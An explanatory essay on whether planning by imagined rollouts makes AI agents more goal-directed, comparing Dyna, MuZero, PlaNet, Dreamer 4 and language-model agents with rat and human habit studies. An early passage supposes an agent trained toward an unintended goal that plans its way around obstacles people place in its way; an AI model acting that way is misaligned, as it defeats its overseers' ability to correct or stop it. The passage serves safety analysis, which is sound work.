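# Does planning by imagined rollouts make artificial agents more goal-directed?

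## Goals, world models and imagined rollouts

In the study of decision-making, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a rat in a maze, a chess program or a language model that operates a computer. Before acting, some agents run an internal model of the world forward to predict where each course of action would probably lead, then take the one with the best predicted result. Others act on habits learned from past experience, like a commuter who drives home without thinking about the route.

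Psychologists have argued over this difference for most of a century. Early stimulus-response theories held that learning strengthens the links between stimuli and an animal's responses. Edward Tolman argued instead that rats learn a map of a maze and use it to find their way, as Dolan and Dayan recount in *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013). Researchers later formalized the dispute in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. Engineers have recently returned to the idea of agents that imagine outcomes, a revival that Zhu's *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) traces to advances in video prediction, robotics and large language models.

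An agent is more goal-directed when its behaviour is more tightly organised around some outcome. Whether planning by imagined rollouts has this effect on artificial agents matters for safety, for two opposing reasons. Training can leave an agent with a goal its designers did not intend, and an agent that plans well toward a wrong goal is more dangerous than one that pursues it less competently, because it can get round obstacles, including any that people have put in its way. But a planner computes its imagined futures before it acts, and if people can read them, they may notice the wrong goal earlier than they would in an agent that goes straight from observation to action.

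### The basic terms

Reinforcement learning expresses an agent's goal entirely through rewards, which are numbers that follow each move and measure how good the immediate result was. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. For example, an agent might be in a corridor that forks into two one-way arms, each three moves long. The left arm ends in a reward of 4, the right arm ends in a reward of 2, and the moves before the end give a reward of 0. A state is the situation the agent is in, which here is its position, and an action is one of the moves open to it there.

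Later rewards usually count for less than early ones. The discount is the factor, between 0 and 1, by which each extra move of delay shrinks a reward. With a discount of 0.9, three successive rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃ add up to

r₁ + 0.9 r₂ + 0.81 r₃.

From the fork, the first two rewards are zero and the third lies at the end of the arm, so turning left is worth 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 and turning right is worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62.

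A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation. Zhu writes it as a function that takes the agent's task and everything it has observed and done so far, and gives a probability for each action. In this simple corridor, the policy needs only the agent's position. A value function is a learned estimate of the total future reward, discounted as above, from a state or an action. An agent that has learned the values 3.24 and 1.62 can turn left at the fork without looking ahead. But it cannot tell from 3.24 what lies down the left arm, because a reward of 4 after three moves and a reward of 3.24 after one have the same value.

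A world model is a learned predictor of what follows from an action, often including its reward, though many researchers use the term more loosely. Zhu's definition includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. It therefore covers a network trained only on videos to predict the next frame. Such a network averages over whatever actions people or robots took in the footage, which limits its use for planning, because an agent at a fork needs separate predictions for turning left and turning right. The reward prediction can also come from a separate component. Zhu mentions learned reward predictors and outside evaluators, such as a vision-language model (a network that handles both images and text) that scores the imagined result. An agent can therefore predict the outcomes of its actions accurately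 and still badly misjudge their value.

A rollout, also called a simulation, is a sequence of imagined actions and outcomes that the agent produces by running its world model forward. In the corridor, two rollouts cover every possibility. An agent can also stop a rollout after a few imagined moves and use its value function to estimate the rest, as in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019). In that paper's small grid world of four connected rooms, searching further ahead reduced the total number of steps the agent took to finish 100 runs.

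Learning or choosing is model-based if it uses an explicit world model and model-free if it doesn't. Dolan and Dayan treat these as the ends of a spectrum and describe the tradeoff between them. Model-free control saves a lot of computation by keeping values in memory. With two options at every move, a full search twenty moves deep has to consider more than a million sequences. But the stored values reflect past experience, even if circumstances have since changed.

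### Planning before a choice and planning between choices

In decision-time planning, an agent runs rollouts just before acting, to choose the action. In background planning, it runs them between decisions to train its policy or value function, which it then uses to act. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes much the same distinction, based on whether the agent uses its model to improve its behaviour while interacting with the environment or to improve itself when it is not interacting. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies planning inside networks with no explicit world model, also places background planning in the training phase and excludes it from its definition of planning.

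The timing of planning determines what we can inspect when the agent acts. A decision-time planner that has just turned left at a fork has predicted where both paths lead and compared the outcomes. A background planner may have run thousands of rollouts earlier and have only two improved value estimates at the fork, one for each path.

Replay is closely related to background planning. In machines, it means that the agent stores a record of the moves it has made and reuses them to revise its values or policy. Van Hasselt and colleagues count this as planning because they use the word for any extra computation that improves predictions or behaviour without new data. They also point out that a replay memory can be indistinguishable from an accurate model in situations the agent has already met. However, a world model can also predict the result of a move the agent has never tried, such as entering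 the right arm, which replay cannot do because the memory holds only what has happened.

In brains, replay is neural activity that researchers can record. Place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at a particular location, sometimes fire in rapid sequence while the animal is resting or asleep, as if it were running a route at high speed. *The hippocampus as a generative model* (Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues, 2026) describes such sequences along paths the animal has never taken, so brain replay is not limited to past experience in the way a machine's stored records are. This does not show that replay serves the next choice. In people, *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found more replay of possible future paths before a choice when planning was more useful, and after feedback, more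 replay of paths the person had visited less in the recent past. Only the replay before the choice looks like prospection, which is imagining possible futures in order to evaluate them; the replay after feedback looks more like memory maintenance.

### Flexibility, coherence and persistence

Goal-directedness is the extent to which behaviour is organised around an outcome. Researchers disagree on how to define it more precisely. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses its capabilities, while *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) denies that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. Much of the difficulty comes from using one word for several abilities, so it helps to distinguish them.

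Flexibility means that behaviour changes at once when the value of the outcome, or the route to it, changes. Psychologists have studied this part of goal-directedness most. Dolan and Dayan give two criteria for a goal-directed action: it reflects knowledge of what the action leads to, and the agent wants that result at the moment of choice. A habit fails the second because it persists after the agent stops wanting the result. Psychologists usually check for this with a revaluation test, in which they change the value of an outcome and see whether behaviour changes without further practice. As an example involving routes, *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) cites work on virtual mazes in which most people, after nine repetitions of a maze, overlooked half of the shortcuts that later became available.

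Coherence means that one goal accounts for the agent's choices across situations and repeated attempts. An agent lacks coherence if it heads for the left end on one visit and the right end on the next when nothing has changed, even if each trip looks sensible on its own. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes a test that scores coherence and persistence separately, but coherence there means the internal consistency of a system's reasoning. A system could reason consistently and still pursue a different goal each day.

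Persistence means keeping to a goal over time and finding another route when one is blocked. That compendium gives its lowest persistence score to a system that abandons a task immediately, and its next lowest to one that keeps at it for two or three steps. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also separates persistence from planning and adaptation, and lists what erodes it in current agents: drift from the original goal, distractions in the environment, and errors that accumulate over long interactions.

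An agent can have any one of coherence, flexibility and persistence without the others. A language-model agent may be flexible but not persistent, adjusting instantly to each new instruction but losing track of its original task fifty steps later. A robot that always sets off for its charging station but stops for good at the first closed door is coherent but not persistent. Persistence without flexibility is perhaps the most worrying combination for an overseer, because such an agent keeps trying different ways to reach an outcome that stopped being worth anything long ago.

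### The fork after a change

Now the left reward drops from 4 to 1. Turning left is worth 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, so turning right, still worth 1.62, is now the better choice. Three agents that learned the corridor when the left reward was 4 arrive at the fork.

One agent is model-free. It stores a value for each move and chooses the move with the larger value. It has not been down the left arm since the change, so its values are still 3.24 for left and 1.62 for right, and it goes left. It will keep going left for several trips if it learns by temporal-difference learning, a standard model-free method in which each move revises the estimate for one position using the estimate for the next. Suppose each revision replaces the old estimate completely. The first trip corrects the value of the last move from 4 to 1, the second corrects the move before it from 3.6 to 0.9, and the third corrects the value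 of going left at the fork from 3.24 to 0.81, so the agent turns right on its fourth visit. If each revision goes only halfway, which is a sensible precaution when rewards are noisy, the agent makes seven trips down the poorer arm before it switches.

The next agent plans at decision time and has an up-to-date reward model, perhaps because someone has told it that the reward at the left end is now 1. Its two rollouts return 0.81 for left and 1.62 for right, so it turns right on its first visit, without ever having experienced the smaller reward.

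The last agent also plans at decision time. It has the same map, runs the same two rollouts and does the same arithmetic, but its reward model is outdated and still gives the left end a reward of 4. It calculates a value of 3.24 for the left rollout and 1.62 for the other, so it chooses to go left.

(A background planner that hears the news lands somewhere in between. The news alone does not touch its stored values. Three imagined moves, worked from the end of the arm back to the fork, would bring them to 1, then 0.9, then 0.81. If it gets time to run them before the next real choice it turns right, and otherwise it goes left like the model-free agent.)

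The agent with the outdated reward model plans correctly. In a sense, it even meets both of Dolan and Dayan's criteria, because it acts on correct knowledge of where the arm leads and heads for the outcome that its reward model currently ranks highest. Simulation helps an agent reach whatever goal its reward model specifies. A deeper search or a more accurate map would therefore still take this agent to the wrong end, and would get it there faster in a more complicated maze.

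How long the mistake lasts depends on whether the reward model learns. If it does, one trip is enough, because the agent finds 1 where it predicted 4, corrects that entry, and turns right next time. Van Hasselt and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that acts on an imaginary shortcut in its map collects the experience that corrects the error. But if the designers have kept the reward model fixed, or trained it on mistaken judgments, more trips may not help, and the agent will then plan a route to the left end every time.

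Both agents go left at the fork, so an onlooker cannot tell which is acting from habit and which from a plan. A revaluation test that checks only behaviour cannot tell them apart either, because both agents fail it. People also tend to read planning into behaviour that may be routine. Gershman and colleagues showed participants a commuter who took the same route home eight times, then opened a shortcut on the map, and 86 percent predicted that the commuter would take it. To tell the two agents apart, someone has to look inside them, where one holds only the number 3.24 and the other holds a predicted path that ends in a reward of 4.

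Researchers hold three views of what rollouts add to goal-directedness. The first is that simulation is what makes an agent goal-directed, because an agent that judges predicted outcomes by how much it values them now can change its behaviour as soon as those values change. The second is that an agent learns to pursue goals during training, sometimes through implicit planning (planning-like computation inside a network with no built-in model or search), and needs no simulation at run time. The third is that simulation can make behaviour less coherent, because errors in the world model can lead the agent to pursue different outcomes from one decision to the next.

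## How artificial agents use imagined rollouts

Which of these views fits an agent depends partly on its design. The most important design choices are where the agent stores its goal and whether it runs rollouts when it acts. An agent that stores its goal in one place and consults it before every move can respond to a change in the goal immediately. If training has spread the goal across a network's weights, the agent needs more training to adopt the change, no matter how much it simulated while learning. Engineers have tried both designs, and several in between, since 1990.

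### Dyna

In 1990 Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, described Dyna, a design that learns from real and imagined moves in exactly the same way. The agent makes a real move, observes the reward and its new position, and revises the value it has stored for that move. It also records the result in its world model, which in Sutton's experiments is a simple table. Then it makes a number of imagined moves. For each one it picks a position and a move, looks up the reward and next position that the model predicts, and revises the stored value again. In the version called Dyna-Q, the revision is

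Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + β [ r + γ e(y) − Q(x, a) ].

Here Q(x, a) is the stored value of making move a at position x, r is the reward, y is the next position, and e(y) is the largest stored value among the moves available at y. γ is the discount, and β sets how much each revision changes the stored value. Researchers call each revision a backup because it carries value back from a later position to an earlier one.

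Suppose someone has corrected the model's entry for the left end of the corridor from 4 to 1, and each revision moves a stored value all the way to its new target (β = 1). Three imagined moves in reverse order then bring the stored values to 1, 0.9 and 0.81, as they did for the background planner at the fork. If the agent instead starts at the fork and works forwards, the first two backups change nothing, because each relies on a later value that is still out of date. Only the last move gets its new value, so the agent needs three forward passes to do what one reverse pass does. Sutton's agents picked their imagined moves at random. The corridor has six moves, so an agent picking at random needs six tries on average to pick each of the three moves in turn, starting from the left end, or about 18 imagined moves in total.

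If nobody reports the change, a Dyna agent has to discover it by going down the left arm once. That trip corrects the model and the value of the last move, and imagined moves can then correct the values of the earlier moves before the next visit. The model-free agent made three wasted trips in the same situation.

Sutton tested the idea in a maze of 54 squares with a reward only at the exit, and compared agents that made 0, 10 or 100 imagined moves for every real one. Without imagined moves, the agent learned just one more step of the route on each trip, working back from the exit. With 100, the agent was usually following the shortest path by its fourth trip.

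A Dyna agent chooses each action by looking up its stored values or policy, without running any simulation. The abstract of *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991) describes this execution as fully reactive. The agent therefore holds its goal in two places, the model's reward entries and the stored values. Only the stored values control behaviour, and background planning keeps them consistent with the model.

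Designers can also add something to the imagined rewards that the environment does not provide. Sutton's Dyna-Q+ adds a bonus to any move the agent has not tried for a long time, proportional to the square root of the time since the last try. Only this version found a shortcut that opened late in the experiment, though it collected reward slightly more slowly while the maze stayed the same. The agent works toward whatever rewards its backups use, and these may differ from the ones its users care about.

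### MuZero

A Dyna agent plans only between moves, whereas MuZero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, plans before every move and also learns from the plan. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, did not give MuZero the rules of the games it played, so it had to learn a model of each game from experience.

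The model has three parts, which train together:

- The encoder turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers inside the network. In Go it reads the last eight board positions, and in Atari video games the last 32 screens and the actions that led to them.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
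- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value.

To simulate three moves down the left arm, MuZero would encode its observation at the fork and then apply the dynamics function three times. It doesn't need to generate an image of the corridor.

The number of possible sequences grows too fast to try them all, so MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which extends a tree of imagined sequences by one new state at a time. Each pass through the tree starts from the present and repeatedly takes the action with the highest score:

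Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average result of the imagined futures that began with action a, rescaled to between 0 and 1. P(a), the policy prior, is the probability that the policy gives to that action before any search. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the action, N is the total for all actions from that state, and c is about 1.25 for searches of MuZero's size. The first term favours actions with good average results so far, while the second favours actions that have a high prior probability but that the search has rarely tried. When a pass reaches an action it has not tried before, the dynamics function predicts one step further, the prediction function estimates the value from there, and the search adds the result to the average for each action along the path from the start.

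For example, a policy trained before the change in the corridor might give left a probability of 0.9 and right 0.1. After nine passes to the left and none to the right, the second term is 0.34 for left and 0.38 for right. If the left-hand futures have scored badly, the next pass goes right. A strong habit therefore delays the search of the alternative but doesn't prevent it.

MuZero runs 800 passes per move in board games and 50 in Atari, and then picks an action with a probability that rises with the number of times the search tried it. Those counts also become training data. The policy learns to match the shares that the search arrived at, and the reward prediction learns to match the reward that MuZero actually received. The value learns to match the final result in board games, or in Atari the rewards of the next few real steps plus the search's own estimate of what follows. Each search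 therefore improves the policy that will guide later searches. (Schrittwieser and colleagues found that a trained MuZero still played Atari well when they cut the search to a single pass, which leaves the choice entirely to the policy.)

MuZero is therefore both a decision-time planner and a background planner. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) use it as a test case partly for this reason in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. MuZero chooses actions by lookahead, as a pure decision-time planner does, and its policy update closely resembles those of recent Dyna-style methods.

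### Value-equivalent models

MuZero trains its model to predict only reward, value and policy. This training does not require the hidden state to match the real state of the game, or even to contain enough information to reconstruct the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that the agent can learn its own internal rules, as long as they lead to accurate planning.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise definition of this kind of model and count MuZero as an example. They start from a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of value functions. A model is value-equivalent to the real environment, with respect to those two sets, if the average of

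r + γ v(next state)

is the same in the model as in the environment, from every state, for every policy and every value function v in the sets. In other words, a one-step backup gives the right number. The definition does not require the model to predict the right next state.

This allows some strange models. Suppose the building with the fork has another corridor, where one position is worth 3.6, the same as the first position in the left arm before the change. A value-equivalent model could predict that turning left at the fork leads to that position. The agent would still plan well, because the backup is 0 + 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24 either way. When the reward at the left end drops to 1, the first position in the left arm becomes worth 0.9, but the position in the other corridor is still worth 3.6. The model then gives the wrong value for turning left, because it was equivalent to the environment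 only for the old values.

Grimm and colleagues proved that enlarging the set of policies or the set of value functions can only rule models out. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, only the true transitions remain once there are as many independent value functions as states and as many independent policies as actions. An agent that trains on one task falls far short of that, so many models remain. Grimm and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a network of limited size can use its capacity for what affects the task. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) adds that conventional methods may model irrelevant aspects of the environment. But relevance depends on the goal, so a model that has discarded everything unrelated to the old goal may lack the information it needs to evaluate a new one.

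Such a model is also hard to interpret, since its imagined states need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Designers may be able to make the states easier to interpret without changing the agent's behaviour much. Hamrick and colleagues trained a version of MuZero that also had to predict its observations, and found that its model was slightly more accurate and its behaviour was much the same.

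MuZero predicts reward, value and policy from the same hidden state, and all three predictions have been trained on the old reward, so there is no single entry that someone could correct from 4 to 1. The agent has to experience the new reward and retrain. Its first trip after the change adds one record to a memory that can hold the last million board games, or 125,000 stretches of Atari play, and most of those records still show a reward of 4. Search helps once the reward prediction is up to date. If the search tree reaches the end of the left arm, it includes the reward of 1, which can override a policy that still favors left. A tree that stops one move short relies instead on a value estimate that may still be out of date.

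### From PlaNet to Dreamer

Zhu distinguishes world models that predict observations, such as the next video frame, from latent models, which predict a compressed internal representation. MuZero and PlaNet both plan with latent models. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues built PlaNet to control simulated bodies, such as a two-legged walker, from camera images (*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, 2018). Unlike MuZero, PlaNet learns to reconstruct those images from its latent states, which gives it much more to learn from than rewards alone, but it doesn't use the reconstructions when it plans.

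PlaNet has no policy network and no value function. It has a model of how latent states change, a model of the reward in each latent state, and a search procedure called the cross-entropy method:

1. Start from a broad random distribution over sequences of actions.
2. Draw many sequences from it, roll each one forward in the model and add up the predicted rewards.
3. Fit a new distribution to the best few sequences, and repeat.
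4. After the last round, carry out only the first action of the resulting plan.
5. Observe what happens, discard the rest of the plan and start again.

Engineers still use this method. In robot-video tests, *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) drew 300 sequences per round, kept the best 10 and ran 15 rounds, so the planner evaluated 4,500 imagined rollouts to choose one action.

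A PlaNet-style agent comes closest to the up-to-date planner at the fork. Its goal sits in the reward model, separate from its knowledge of how the world moves, and it recomputes its whole plan at each step. If someone corrects the reward model, the very next plan reflects the correction. The design's weakness is its limited horizon. It has no value function to estimate rewards beyond that horizon, so a PlaNet agent that looks two moves ahead from the fork predicts no reward in either arm and has no basis for preferring one. Discarding the plan at every step lets the agent adapt to each new observation, but it also means the agent keeps to a goal only as long as each new search arrives at that goal again.

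Dreamer uses latent rollouts only during training. The agent practises inside its world model until it has a good policy, then acts using that policy alone. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists papers from 2020, 2021 and 2025 on the first three versions. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) introduced the latest, Dreamer 4, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. It learned to play the video game Minecraft from recordings, without interacting with the game during training.

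The agent's training has three phases. In the first, a network called the world model learns from 2,541 hours of human play to predict how the game will look next, given what the player has seen and done. In the second, the researchers add a label for one of 20 tasks, and the network learns to predict what the human players did in each task and when they earned a reward. This gives it a reward model and a policy that imitates people. In the third, the world model is frozen and the agent practises in imagination. Each rollout starts from a recorded moment. The policy picks actions, the world model predicts the results, and the reward model scores them. A value function estimates what would come after the rollout ends. Training then makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the value function estimated and less likely if it turned out worse, with a penalty for straying too far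 from the policy that imitates people.

After training, the policy chooses mouse and keyboard actions from the recent screens and the task label, without using rollouts. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent of 1,000 hour-long games and found a diamond in 0.7 percent. An agent built on Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model, and trained only by imitation made the pickaxe in 11 percent. Training on imagined rollouts also helped Dreamer 4 reach each milestone more often and faster than its own imitation policy did.

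Dreamer 4 gets through those hour-long games by following a fixed sequence of task labels, written by the researchers, which directs it to one intermediate task after another. Much of the long-term goal is therefore in that list rather than in the agent. The agent's discount suggests that it did not learn to persist by imagining the distant future. The discount is 0.997 per action, and the agent takes 20 actions a second, so a reward loses half its value for every 12 seconds of delay. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond, and a diamond that far away has practically no value to the agent.

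The task label can also affect the policy and the reward model, but not the part of the network that predicts the game. Otherwise, a network trained on many successful diamond hunts might predict a diamond simply because the label named one as the goal. For a similar reason, the researchers trained the predictor on a representative sample of play and used the extra recordings of successes only for the policy and reward model.

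Dreamer 4's goal can therefore be changed in two ways. If the new goal is a task it has already trained on, changing the task label redirects it immediately, without any planning. But if the reward for an existing task changes, as at the fork, the researchers have to retrain the reward model and then give the agent more practice in imagination. Until they do, the agent keeps turning left out of habit.

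### Language-model agents that query a world model

In language-model agents, a state is often text, such as a description of a room, and a rollout is a series of predicted descriptions. The agent usually gets its goal as a written instruction.

WebDreamer, a web agent from 2025, works somewhat like a small PlaNet. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) describes the loop in its rerun of the released code. The agent proposes three actions. For each action, a language model acting as the world model runs three separate simulations. In each simulation, it predicts what the action would change, proposes a next action, and repeats these steps up to a fixed horizon. A language model then scores each simulation ten times, giving 1 for success, 0.5 for being on the right track and 0 otherwise. The agent carries out the action with the highest average score. The paper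 reports that agents that already had tutorials to follow gained little from a world model.

In *Imagine-then-Plan*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the agent decide how far ahead to look. They first trained a language model on recorded steps to serve as a world model, which predicts the next observation from the current state and an action. For each decision, the agent reads its instruction and situation, then picks a horizon from zero to a maximum that depends on the environment (five steps for household chores, eight for simulated science experiments). The policy then proposes an action and the world model predicts its result, and they repeat this until they reach the horizon. Finally, the agent reads the imagined sequence, writes a short reflection on whether it shows progress or trouble, and chooses a real action from the ones allowed.

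For instance, an agent that has to put a heated mug on a table might choose to imagine zero steps ahead while it walks to the cupboard, and three once it is holding the mug. It might then imagine putting the mug on the table cold. On reflection, it would notice that it had skipped the microwave, and it would go there first.

Liu and colleagues tested the method with the language model's weights unchanged, and also trained a version to choose how far ahead to imagine. To get training examples, they showed the policy imagined futures of different lengths at each step of an expert's recording. They picked the length that gave the expert's action the highest probability after subtracting a penalty for each imagined step. The agent learned to imitate these choices and then practised by reinforcement learning, where each imagined step reduced its reward by 0.2. A single five-step lookahead would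 therefore cancel the environment's highest possible reward, which was 1. Training like this teaches the agent to pursue its task and also to plan as little as it can.

When Liu and colleagues fixed the number of steps the agent imagined ahead, success on the household tasks peaked at three steps and then fell, because the world model got more facts wrong the further ahead it predicted. Looking ahead also takes time. The trained agent typically spent 14 seconds on a decision, more than half of it on imagining.

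An ordinary language-model agent also writes about the future before it acts. It might write that the mug is probably in the cupboard and that it should then go to the microwave. Zhu argues that language models pick up implicit knowledge of the consequences of actions because their training text is full of examples, so this reasoning can contain an informal rollout. But the agent may skip steps, leave the outcome vague or write no prediction at all. In Imagine-then-Plan, each imagined step pairs a specific action with a specific predicted observation, and the world model was trained on real examples of such pairs. If the agent then takes the imagined action, anyone can compare the prediction with what happened.

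Extra thinking of any kind might help an agent, so Liu and colleagues also compared their method with agents that had no world model but spent a similar amount of computation drafting and revising actions. On the household tasks, with no extra training, agents using imagined rollouts succeeded 41 percent of the time and the best alternative 36 percent, a difference of seven tasks out of 140. With training, the scores were 89 and 78 percent, but rollouts may not account for the whole gap. Without its reinforcement-learning stage, the trained agent that used rollouts scored 71 percent, below the alternative's 78.

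Imagine-then-Plan differs from the older planners in two ways. First, it imagines one future per decision and comments on it, while MuZero and PlaNet compare many futures by numerical score, so it finds a better option only if the reflection happens to suggest one. Second, its world model reads the task instruction along with the current state, a connection that Dreamer 4 blocks. A language model given the task instruction could drift toward predicting that the agent succeeds.

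The instruction is easy to change, and a new one takes effect at the next decision. How the agent responds to a changed reward depends on the instruction's wording. An agent told to go to the left end would keep going left after the reward there fell to 1, because the instruction doesn't mention the reward. It would turn right if told to collect the larger reward, provided its world model or observations included the change.

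The table compares the designs on the points that matter at the fork.

| Design | Where the goal sits | When rollouts run | What happens if the reward changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna | In the world model's reward entries, with a second copy in the stored values or policy | Between real moves, one imagined move at a time | The agent keeps its old habit until backups carry the new reward to the fork |
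| MuZero | In reward, value and policy predictions that share one hidden state | Before each move; the results also serve as training data | The agent needs new experience and retraining; search can overrule an outdated policy once the reward prediction is right |
| PlaNet | In a separate reward model | Before each move | The next plan follows a corrected reward model, if the reward lies within the horizon |
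| Dreamer 4 | In the task label, and in the reward model, value function and policy trained for that task | During training only | A new label switches between known tasks at once; a new reward for the same task requires retraining |
| Imagine-then-Plan | In the written instruction | Before each move, unless the agent chooses a horizon of zero | A new instruction takes effect at the next decision; without one, the agent must notice the change and see that it matters |

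## The view that simulation makes an agent goal-directed

Some researchers think that running rollouts at the moment of choice, as PlaNet does, is what makes an agent goal-directed. PlaNet turns right at the fork as soon as someone corrects its reward model, whereas Dreamer 4 keeps turning left until it is trained further. This view comes from experiments on rats, and AI safety researchers have since used a similar idea to explain how an AI system might pursue a goal in ways its designers didn't anticipate.

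### Actions and habits

The psychologists Dickinson and Balleine proposed the two criteria for a goal-directed action, which are that the agent knows what the action leads to and currently wants that result. To test for desire, experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever and then fetch a food pellet from a tray. They next put the rat off the pellets, by letting it eat its fill or by pairing them with illness, and let it press again. They deliver no food during this test, because otherwise the rat could learn from new experience that pressing is no longer rewarding. To test for knowledge, they make the pellets arrive just as often without a press as with one. As Dolan and Dayan explain, a rat that presses in order to get food should then press less.

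After moderate training, rats that no longer want the pellets press the lever much less, but after extensive training they keep pressing. The same movement can therefore be goal-directed early in training and habitual later.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explained this pattern with two ways of computing the value of a press. One is a tree search, which chains together short predictions: pressing delivers food to the tray, and going to the tray gets the pellet. If the pellet is now worthless, the search assigns no value to pressing. The other is a cache, a stored value like the one that makes the model-free agent keep turning left at the fork.

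Daw and colleagues' simulations suggest why a brain would also use a cache. Each system tracks how uncertain its estimates are, and the more certain one controls the action. Search has control early on, because one new observation immediately affects every sequence that includes it, while cached values need many repetitions to become accurate. But searching a large tree requires approximations, so each extra step adds some error. With enough practice, the cache becomes more reliable for pressing, which is two steps from the food, while search keeps control of going to the tray, which is one step away. Rats show roughly this pattern, although Daw and colleagues consider the evidence about the tray weaker. Rats that work for two different foods with two different actions also stay sensitive to devaluation after long training. In the simulations, this happens because the same amount of experience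 has to cover more possibilities.

In this theory, the cache and the search serve the same ends, and a habit is an approximation to a plan that takes less computation. The theory therefore allows a habitual agent to have a purpose, but it implies that the agent's behaviour can stop serving that purpose when circumstances change, and that search keeps the behaviour in line with it.

### The two-step task

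A revaluation test gives very little data per subject because the surprise only works once. The two-step task, which Daw and others designed for people, gives hundreds of informative choices. In a simple version, each round begins with a choice between two symbols, A and B. In 70 percent of rounds, A leads to one screen and B to the other, and in the rest the computer swaps the destinations. Each screen pays out with a probability that drifts slowly between 25 and 75 percent.

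The most revealing rounds are those where a rare transition ends in a reward. Suppose that a player chooses A, lands on B's usual screen and wins. Suppose also that all values started at 0.5 and that each result moves an estimate halfway towards 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. A simple model-free learner raises the value of A to 0.75, because it chose A and won, and chooses A again. A planner raises the value of the screen to 0.75 instead, and then works out how likely each symbol is to lead there:

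A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B = 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675.

The agent switches to B, which has never given it a reward. Most people's choices look like a mixture of the two strategies, in proportions that vary widely from person to person.

If model-based choice is goal-directed control, people who plan more on this task should also do better on a revaluation test. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 90 people online. Participants alternated between two versions of the game, one for gold coins and one for silver, and paid one cent for every choice. After 200 rounds, the researchers told them that the container for one kind of coin was full, so collecting more of that kind would earn them nothing. They then had ten more rounds for each kind of coin, without seeing the results of their choices. The sensible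 response was to stop playing for the worthless coin and save the cent.

The researchers scored each person by subtracting the number of responses for the worthless coin from the number for the valuable one. Scores clustered at 10, for people who adapted perfectly, and at 0, for people who kept responding equally for both. People whose earlier choices were one standard deviation more model-based scored 1.26 points higher on average. The strength of a person's model-free learning was not detectably related to their score. When Gillan and colleagues split the sample at the median, the half that had formed habits showed no sign of model-based learning. Participants seemed to understand which coins were worthless. Given four seconds to grab whatever coins they liked, they took an average of 5.4 valuable ones and 0.6 worthless ones.

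In that experiment, though, a coloured border told participants which coin was at stake, so they could have decided to stop without using what they had learned about the symbols. A second experiment, with 95 new people, ruled this out. Each screen now gave its own kind of coin, and the researchers made one kind much easier to win until participants chose the symbol leading to it on 72 percent of rounds. The researchers then made that coin worthless. To adapt, participants had to know which symbol usually led to which coin, and those whose choices were more model-based again adapted better.

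The word "protects" in the paper's title is too strong for this evidence, because the researchers did not manipulate how much participants planned. The correlation remained after controlling for how well people understood the instructions, but motivation could still explain some of it. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* show that planning does not earn more on the original two-step task, so the people who plan anyway may just be more conscientious and so take more notice of an announcement about a full container. *Devaluation and sequential decisions* (Friedel, Koch and colleagues, 2014) found a similar correlation using real food, which participants ate until they no longer wanted it, but the sample was only 18 men and the researchers had to exclude several of them.

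There is also some doubt about whether a habit has to be blind to value. Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025), in *Motivational control of habits*, taught 41 people which company emblem went with which invented currency, and separately which button earned which currency. Seeing an emblem then made people press the matching button more often, a tendency that some psychologists attribute to a habit system. When the researchers made one currency worthless, its emblem lost this effect. If cue-driven responses can follow a change in value, then passing a revaluation test is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. (The explanation is unsettled. The researchers had predicted that activity would rise in a brain region that they associate with controlling such responses, and it fell.)

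### Habits that look like plans

The two-step task is also an imperfect test of planning, because an agent can make a planner's choices without predicting anything. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes simulated agents that do this. One of them follows four fixed rules. After a reward on A's usual screen it chooses A, and after a reward on B's it chooses B. After no reward, it chooses the symbol that usually leads to the other screen. If it chooses A, reaches B's screen by a rare transition and is rewarded there, it switches to B as a planner would, but it has only learned to treat the location of the last reward as a cue.

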